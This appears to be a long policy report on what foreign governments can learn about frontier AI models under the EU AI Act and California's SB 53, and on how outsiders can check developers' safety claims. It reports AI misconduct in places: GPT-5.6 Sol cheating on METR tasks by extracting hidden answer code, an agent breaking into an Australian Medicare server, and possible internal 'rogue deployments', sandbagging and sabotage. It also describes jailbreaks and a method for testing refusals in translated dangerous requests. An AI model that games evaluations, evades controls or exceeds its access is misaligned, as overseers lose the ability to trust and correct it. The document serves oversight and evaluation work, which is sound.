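### What the AI Act requires

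The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Chinese developer that offers its model in France is therefore subject to the same law as Mistral.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though this threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. California's threshold is ten times higher, so some models fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

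The developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Very little of the resulting paperwork has to be public. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask. It must offer different information to companies that want to build the model into their products. The article requires it to publish only a summary of the content used in training. That summary may help an author who suspects a company of using her books, but a cyber security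 agency would learn almost nothing from it about what the model can do.

### The Model Report

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Article 55* still requires a company that stays out of the code to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

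Signatories must write a Model Report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires it to cover:

- the model's abilities and tendencies, the versions on sale and how their safeguards differ;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold;
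- all test results relevant to the risks, how staff elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or the reasons for not using any;
- how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months.

A Model Report has to cover elicitation and the conditions that would undermine the developer's conclusion. Its random samples should serve much the same purpose as an example question. Reed and colleagues found gaps on all three points in the system cards they checked, so the AI Office should receive much of the information that a foreign ministry can't get from a system card.

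The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the AI Office gets it without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. The office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the company immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. With that extension, the full report on a model that went on sale on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, could have arrived as late as 24 September. Until then, even the AI Office might have had the developer's conclusion without the test results behind it.

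Signatories must also keep the report current. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires updating the report, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it generally sends a new version of the report at least every six months, with a dated list of what changed and why.

### How much of the Model Report is public

Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the European Commission's text does not require them to mark removals.

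Another exemption covers a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer has to justify this to the AI Office but does not have to publish a summary. The exemption sensibly reduces paperwork for small models, but developers often base a safety conclusion on a comparison with an earlier model, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Outsiders would especially want to see the reasoning in such cases.

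So European law does not guarantee foreign officials a useful safety document. Most of what they can read about Claude or GPT comes from the companies' system cards, which contain far more than the code's minimum summary.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it and require a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

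The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that is probably wrong, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

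One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, a company can face the full fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

The Commission did not name the companies. In October it was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 stresses that the requests do not show that anyone broke the law. A ministry in Peru that uses one of these models cannot tell whether European officials have asked about it or were satisfied with the answers.

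The Commission may eventually depend less on what companies tell it. The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on the German news site Heise. It also has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Staffing may limit how much the EU AI Office can check. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

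Companies may also resist disclosure. Oxford Law Blogs (July 2025) argued that a company could claim trade secret protection with little evidence, while regulators might have to go to court to see the material. This concern applies less to companies that signed the code, since they have promised the AI Office an unredacted report, but it may still apply to the others.

### California's SB 53

Unlike the European system, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish their main safety documents and gives the regulator relatively little else. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

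A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside testers and protects its weights from theft. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Officials could notice changes like Anthropic's May 2026 redefinition of its CB-2 threshold this way, although a company might not consider a change material if it sees it as only a clarification.

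Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new model or a substantially changed one. This contains basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers have to add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
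- what else they did to follow their framework.

A system card that includes this information can serve as the transparency report, so officials don't need to look for a separate legal document.

California defines deployment broadly, as making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. By this definition, giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could fix their software was probably a deployment. The restricted release may have kept the model outside the EU's rules. California's definition is more useful to a country worried about a powerful model that only a few companies can use.

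The law does little to guarantee the quality of disclosures, however. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the law sets no particular standard for them. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A report could comply while including nothing from the STREAM checklist except a summary of the result.

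### Redactions, confidential reports and false statements

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is more helpful to a foreign official than the European summary, because the official can at least see that something is missing.

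Developers send two kinds of report to Cal OES, California's emergency services office, that are not available under the state's public records law. Large developers send a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, usually every three months. All covered developers also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. From January 2027 Cal OES will produce a yearly report on incidents, but it must combine and anonymise the information.

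Earlier drafts would have made more information public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and made the internal-use assessments confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also can't mislead the public about whether they follow their own framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore be wrong that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 without having broken the law, if its staff had reasonable grounds for the decision. An honest mistake would not be exempt if a company's staff had ignored obvious evidence.

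"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if they have certain causes, such as help with a weapon or an attack carried out without meaningful human oversight. A developer that exaggerated how well its chatbot gives medical advice in Swahili probably would not break this law, though it might break a consumer protection law.

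This table compares what the EU and California require. "The EU" here means the Act together with the code that most leading developers have signed.

| Who receives it | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Summary of training content; summary of the Model Report where the code requires one | Safety framework; transparency report; descriptions of redactions |
| The regulator | Full Model Report; reports of serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical incidents |
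| The company, unless a regulator obtains it | Detailed architecture; full descriptions of tests and safeguards; records of key decisions | Redacted passages; the full assessments behind the summaries |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against the model pursuing unintended goals, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could.

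The accusation does not appear to have led to a lawsuit, which only California's Attorney General can bring. It remains an allegation, and OpenAI's reading may be right. The Midas Project had no special access to the model. It made its case by comparing the published framework with the published system card, and officials in another country could do the same.

It also shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow rules they wrote themselves. A developer can avoid a lawsuit by writing a vaguer framework, which would make the next dispute harder for outsiders to settle.

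### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in New York's financial regulator will issue yearly reports, which may be the main benefit for a foreign ministry, since the leading developers already publish frameworks under California's law.

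Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, two years before the audits that California dropped would have started. An auditor with access to a company's records could discover that staff had skipped a test or that a safeguard existed only on paper, which nobody can learn from a system card. The audits would help foreign governments somewhat if developers had to publish only a statement that they passed, and much more if they had to publish the exceptions that the auditor found.

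An audit of whether a company followed its framework would also not show whether the framework was any good. For example, if an auditor had confirmed that Anthropic applied its CB-2 definition correctly, officials would still not know whether the definition was too narrow.

### The Medicare breach under both laws

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in mid-August 2026 and reported it to Australia about 26 days later. The case is a good test of whether the confidential reporting rules would help a third country.

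Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. On that schedule, OpenAI would have had to send a first report around 20 August. It is unclear whether the rule covers a research agent that broke into an Australian server, since the Act mainly addresses risks in the EU. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the AI Office and perhaps to national authorities in the EU, but not to the Australian government.

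California might not have received a report either. SB 53's list of critical incidents mostly covers those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, but OpenAI found no evidence that the Medicare agent had opened patient records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

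European reporting seems to work for some incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face. But a country such as Australia still depends on the company or another government to tell it about an incident.

### What Kenya's health ministry could obtain about Claude Opus 5.5

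Suppose that Kenya's health ministry is considering Claude Opus 5.5 for clinics and laboratories, that the model is above both computing thresholds, and that Anthropic follows the code it signed. The public column in this table shows only what the two laws require, though Anthropic publishes more.

| What the ministry wants to know | What the public gets | What the AI Office gets |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in Swahili? | A list of supported languages | No specific requirement |
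| Why is it below CB-2? | A summary of the assessment and its result | The detailed justification, and when it would no longer hold |
| What did it do in the tests? | A summary of the results | All relevant results, with random samples from each test |
| Which safeguards does each version have? | General restrictions on use, and perhaps a high-level description of the safeguards | A description of the versions and how their safeguards differ |
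| Did outsiders test it? | How far evaluators were involved | Their reports, where confidentiality allows |
| Has it been involved in a serious incident? | From 2027, anonymised information from California | Reports with dates, harm and causes |

On the day of release, the ministry could get everything in the middle column except the incident information, without asking anyone. It could check Anthropic's framework to see what CB-2 means and look for descriptions of redactions. It would also learn how much outsiders such as METR had contributed.

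The ministry would know much less about whether the evidence applies to Kenya. The code does not require the Model Report to cover safeguards in particular languages, so even the AI Office might not be able to tell the ministry how often Opus 5.5 refuses dangerous requests in Swahili.

The two columns differ most on the CB-2 decision. Unlike Anthropic's public summary, the Model Report has to state the conditions that would undermine the company's reasoning. If one of those conditions was that the model stops making errors in scientific literature, the Kenyan ministry could watch for that in its own laboratories, but it would need the report to know to do so.

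California also requires the transparency report to include a way to contact the developer. The ministry can use it to ask Anthropic about all these gaps, but the law does not require Anthropic to answer.

### Whether legal liability helps a foreign reader

These laws give Kenya some assurance that a voluntary system card does not. Anthropic publishes one version of its card worldwide, so an official in Nairobi reads the same statements for which the company could face a penalty in California. The AI Office also holds a fuller account of the same model in the Model Report. A Kenyan ministry never sees that report but still benefits from it, because a company would take a serious risk by publishing one thing and telling the regulator another.

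The size of the benefit depends on the penalty and the chance of detection. For a company that takes in $20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. If the Attorney General caught one false statement in ten and always won the full amount, the expected penalty per false statement would be $100,000. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, but that fine is for breaking the Act or misleading the Commission, not directly for a false statement in a system card. Bad publicity and angry customers may deter a company more than California's penalty does.

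The threat of a lawsuit also deters false claims better when they are precise than when they are vague. Anthropic has records that would settle whether the score it reported for Opus 5.5 on its AI research test is right, but nobody could easily prove that a risk was not "low". Officials can therefore trust the numbers and named procedures in a card more than its adjectives, and should be a little suspicious if developers start using adjectives instead.

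A foreign state can't use any of these legal mechanisms itself. If Kenya believed that a card was false, it could write to California's Attorney General, who would decide whether to act. Kenya could not make the company reveal a redacted passage, repeat a test or answer a further question. The regulators also have their own priorities. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the AI Office test a model to investigate systemic risks "at Union level", so a risk that mainly affected clinics in East Africa might not qualify.

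### Ways to ask for more

The most promising route is the AI Act's confidentiality article. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, it lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in third countries. The exchange must be necessary and respect international and trade agreements, and the two sides need an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

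This clause could give a country such as Kenya or Canada access to parts of a Model Report. But the clause only permits sharing, so the Commission can refuse. The recipient also has to be a regulatory authority, which could be a problem for a country whose AI institute has no regulatory powers. The Commission does not appear to have announced sharing any Model Report this way.

The same article still lets the Commission spread warnings, including through cross-border cooperation. This may matter more in an emergency, because the Commission could tell another government that a model had a serious flaw without handing over the developer's report.

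SB 53 has no similar clause. Cal OES and the Attorney General can send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. Australia might hear about an incident from the US government through their intelligence partnership, but Kenya would have less reason to expect to be told.

Freedom of information law gives these governments little access. California has exempted the confidential reports. The EU's right of access to documents belongs to EU citizens and residents, and the institutions can withhold documents to protect commercial interests. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI commits its parties to exchange useful information where appropriate, but it does not entitle them to a developer's files.

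Companies may be able to get more information than governments can. A Kenyan software firm that wants to build Claude into a product for the European market could probably ask for the documentation that the AI Act reserves for businesses building on a model. This documentation should describe the model's capabilities and limitations, but not the full risk assessment. If the developer refused, the firm could complain to the AI Office, which such businesses have a legal right to do, according to Mondaq. A health ministry that only uses the model in its own country would probably not qualify.

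The ministry can also ask Anthropic directly. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive a Model Report, but the company can generally still show its own document to a customer. Anthropic might agree to share a few pages under a confidentiality agreement to win a national health contract, but it would have much less reason to do so for a pilot in two clinics.

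## Checking a developer's claims without the weights

If Anthropic sent Kenya's health ministry only the public system card, the ministry could still check part of it. Its staff could test in an afternoon whether Claude answers medical questions in Swahili, but they could not learn from Claude's answers whether anyone at Anthropic reads the alerts from the company's monitoring system.

### What it takes to check a claim

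*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators can query the model before its release, read its raw reasoning, switch off its classifiers and use a helpful-only version. They also see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and have at least 20 business days for their evaluation.

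At AL2, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. At AL3, evaluators can examine and change the model's internal activity and read the developer's full test reports and transcripts.

A ministry with an ordinary customer account has less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a tester faces the commercial safeguards, and that usage limits may keep it from running enough tests. The table lists some claims and the access an outsider would need to check each one.

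| What an outsider needs | Access level | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | None | The safeguards OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 match those its framework requires |
| A customer's API account | Below AL1 | The model on sale refuses to help with a nerve agent |
| A version without safeguards | AL1, or AL2 for fine-tuning | GPT-5.6 is below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement |
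| Weights or internal records | AL3 | Mythos 5.1 did not hold back on purpose while working inside Anthropic |

Developers often make several of these claims in one paragraph. In its July 2026 card, OpenAI writes that it treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. It adds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A customer can try the safeguards, and an evaluator with AL1 access can look for High capability in self-improvement. But whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how much risk is acceptable, and two people with the same access could disagree about that.

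The three levels are the researchers' interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. The researchers worked from public information, so some evaluators may get more access than the paper records. As far as they could tell in January, no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with full access to its internals, so outsiders had probably checked very few of the claims in the last row.

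### Comparing documents

The easiest check is to compare a system card with the developer's previous card and with the framework in force on release day. An official can look for tests that have disappeared, thresholds that have been reworded, and safeguards that the framework requires but the card does not describe. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on this kind of comparison.

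Governments can also compare a developer's claim with the exact words of the outside evaluator said to have confirmed it. OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, wrote only that it did not believe the model met the Critical threshold, which is higher. METR therefore supported a weaker claim than OpenAI's, and a summary saying that METR "agreed" with OpenAI would hide the difference.

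Officials can also find weak arguments by reading them closely. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A careful reader could have raised that objection without seeing anything confidential.

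METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". An outsider would probably need the survey responses to catch that. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish the "very low" rating, but it agreed with the rating because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

If a ministry still has doubts after reading the documents, it can ask the developer for an attestation, a short formal statement. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A developer might be more willing to give a foreign ministry this kind of yes-or-no answer than to share the results themselves, though the ministry would still have to trust the company.

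### Rerunning a public test

A government with an API account can rerun a public test and compare its score with the developer's. For a fair comparison it needs the developer's exact settings, and most published results omit at least some of them. A different score is therefore a reason to question the developer, but it doesn't prove that the system card is wrong.

Chance also makes scores differ. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent on a test with 500 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 3.5 points either side. A ministry that ran the same test and got 78 per cent would have no reason to dispute the developer's score.

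Rerunning a benchmark cannot detect contamination, because a model trained on the answers will do just as well the second time. To get around this, the ministry could ask local doctors to write 200 new questions about diseases common in the country and keep them off the internet. The score would not be comparable with the scores in the system card, but it would be more useful for the ministry's own clinics.

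Reruns also measure dangerous abilities poorly, because the safeguards on the commercial product interfere. For example, a ministry that reran a hacking test on Opus 5.5 might mostly measure the older model that handles those requests.

### Testing refusals in national languages

System cards often don't report whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili as in English, but the ministry can test this with a customer account. It could write 300 dangerous requests in English, have people translate them into Swahili, and send both versions to the model. Native speakers should judge the answers, because automated scoring did badly in Swahili when the international network of AI safety institutes tried it. The ministry should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score despite being useless in a clinic.

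Translated pairs make the comparison simple. Suppose the model treats the two versions differently for six requests, and each time it answers in Swahili and refuses in the other language. If the model were equally safe in both languages, each of the six would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Just six failures would therefore give the ministry fairly good evidence that the model is less safe in Swahili.

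Developers monitor accounts for misuse and may suspend one that sends hundreds of requests about poisons. The ministry can warn the developer first, but then the developer knows which account belongs to the tester. The ministry could run most of the test under an agreement and repeat a small part from an ordinary account to see whether the answers differ.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model refuses every one of the 300 Swahili requests. The ministry will want to know how high the true failure rate could still be. Let p be the rate at which the model fails, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

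(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. (The intervals given earlier for UK AISI's cyber ranges left 2.5 per cent at each end. Here only the upper end matters, so it gets the full 5 per cent.)

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
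| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean trials only just exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent. They do not exclude a rate of 0.5 per cent, because a model that fails once in 200 requests would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 22 per cent of the time. If people in the country sent that model 10,000 such requests a year, it would answer about 50 of them.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1.6 per cent.

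An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities would need fewer trials. The evaluator can check how likely the model was to begin a rare bad answer, instead of asking the same question thousands of times and waiting for one to appear. A customer may not have access to log-probabilities.

### Chosen prompts and determined attackers

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the ministry cares about. Staff are more likely to think of ten dangerous subjects and word a request on each in 30 ways than to write 300 unrelated requests. If the model reliably refuses or reliably answers everything on a given subject, the ministry has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The correct bound will usually be somewhere between the two.

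The requests also cover only what the staff thought to try. A model that passes on requests written in formal Swahili may still fail on slang, a mixture of Swahili and English, or a photograph of a handwritten note. Charnock and colleagues point out that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to cover by sampling. They add that testers who can only send prompts and read answers have not been able to reliably detect jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards) or backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

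Attackers make things worse by looking for requests that work. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried about 140 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and copy methods that worked for others. Once someone has posted a working jailbreak, the failure rate on ordinary requests gives the ministry almost no information about how often the model will fail when people use that jailbreak.

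So a test that turns up no dangerous answers can support a claim such as "patients who ask ordinary questions will rarely get dangerous answers", but it is very weak evidence that criminals can't get them. The ministry would do better to assume that they can, since UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

### Looking for traces in the real world

Outsiders can check some claims against evidence that the developer does not control. Mozilla, for example, reported that it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla has its own reputation to protect, and Firefox's source code is public, so programmers in any country can look at the repairs.

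This is good evidence that the model could find real flaws in large, well-maintained software. The number does not show how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used, how many false alarms Mozilla's staff had to discard, or how many of the flaws a cheaper model would have found. Mozilla also depended on Anthropic for access to the model.

Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of documents about unfixed flaws. Once it releases the documents, outsiders can check them against the hashes. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the model found the flaw without much human help.

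### Comparing with open-weight models

Governments can run open-weight models without safeguards and test whether these models can already do what a developer says its closed model can do. AISLE, a security company that develops its own AI tools for finding flaws, tried this in April 2026 with some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. It reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of them when its staff supplied the relevant code.

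That result shows that models smaller than Mythos Preview can spot these particular flaws once someone points them to the right code. It is a warning for governments that hoped to keep such abilities from attackers by restricting one model.

But AISLE's staff already knew where the flaws were, because Anthropic had published them. Much of the work of finding an unknown flaw is deciding where to look among millions of lines of code and then proving that the flaw is real. The test did not show that a small model could do this alone, or that it could turn the flaws into working attacks as Mythos Preview had. It also covered only a handful of the thousands of flaws Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found.

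A government that repeats such a test should also give the model the repaired version of the code. If the model reports a flaw there too, it may be flagging all code as dangerous. The next step would be to give the model the whole program with no hint. If a small model found the flaw that way, with few false alarms, that would be much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic claimed.

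### Private evaluators

To check claims about what a model can do without its safeguards, a foreign government depends on someone with more access. Apart from the government institutes, this is usually a private evaluator such as METR. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations that METR has done since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. It did the other three, all in 2025, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

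METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and it could not do most of its evaluations without that access.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a good outside evaluation can add. METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

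| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. After METR threw out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

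An official who saw only the first figure would have thought the matter much more settled than it was. Counting the cheating as success probably exaggerates the model's ability to do long projects, since finding the answer is easier than doing the work. But this cheating takes skill at exploiting software, so a cyber agency would be wrong to treat those attempts as simple failures.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had provided, so the conclusion is less independent of OpenAI than the measurements are.

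### Who decides what gets published

METR did the Sol evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

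OpenAI had set the same condition in November 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After another OpenAI evaluation, Sato, who works at METR, listed material removed from the public version, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions. That is probably true, but a reader in another country cannot check it.

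For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered detailed questions about how they used and monitored AI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

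The companies kept other kinds of influence. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and they could redact facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons makes the report less useful to a ministry that needs to choose a supplier.

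Anthropic has sometimes shown an outside reviewer more than it shows the public. In early 2026 it gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed both the February version and a revised one from March, and published the two reviews with an account of how they differed. Officials can therefore see that Anthropic changed its report after METR read it.

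### A conclusion without its evidence

In November 2026 METR published a much deeper study, in which the redactions mattered more. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, data on training and computing power, and results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

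Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

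That argument is serious and applies to more than this one report. If explaining why AI progress is speeding up would itself speed it up further, even a well-meaning developer could not safely publish the explanation. A foreign government would have to send its own cleared experts to read the explanation or trust someone else's experts.

The study also shows that accurate public evidence can mislead. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. With unreleased models included, METR's figure on the same kind of measure was 1.9. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain, but no customer could have tested them.

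Even with this access, METR remained unsure about a lot. It thought the measure might exaggerate real improvement because the measure relies on easily checked tasks. Employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. The range of 1.3 to 3 is more reliable than the headline figure of 2.

### Days instead of weeks

A lack of time limits what private and government evaluators can find. The EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got far less. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half of what the code suggests.

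In one to three weeks, evaluators can run their existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build software that brings out the model's full ability, or repeat a run that went wrong. If a system card reports that evaluators found nothing in that time, this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

One reason developers set short deadlines is that they may keep changing a model until just before release, so evaluators who start 20 business days before release may test a version that nobody will use. Developers could partly make up for short deadlines by giving evaluators more information or deeper access, although neither fully replaces time.

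When a card cites an outside evaluator, a foreign official should check how long the evaluator had, which version it tested, whether the safeguards were off, and who approved the text. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside evaluations, usually through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some of these researchers work for METR and Apollo, which would probably gain from more demand for outside audits, but the terms METR has disclosed support their point.

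### What embedded assessors might add

Some claims are about the company rather than the model, such as whether its monitors cover all the work that AI agents do internally. No test through an API can check these. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the developer, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work.

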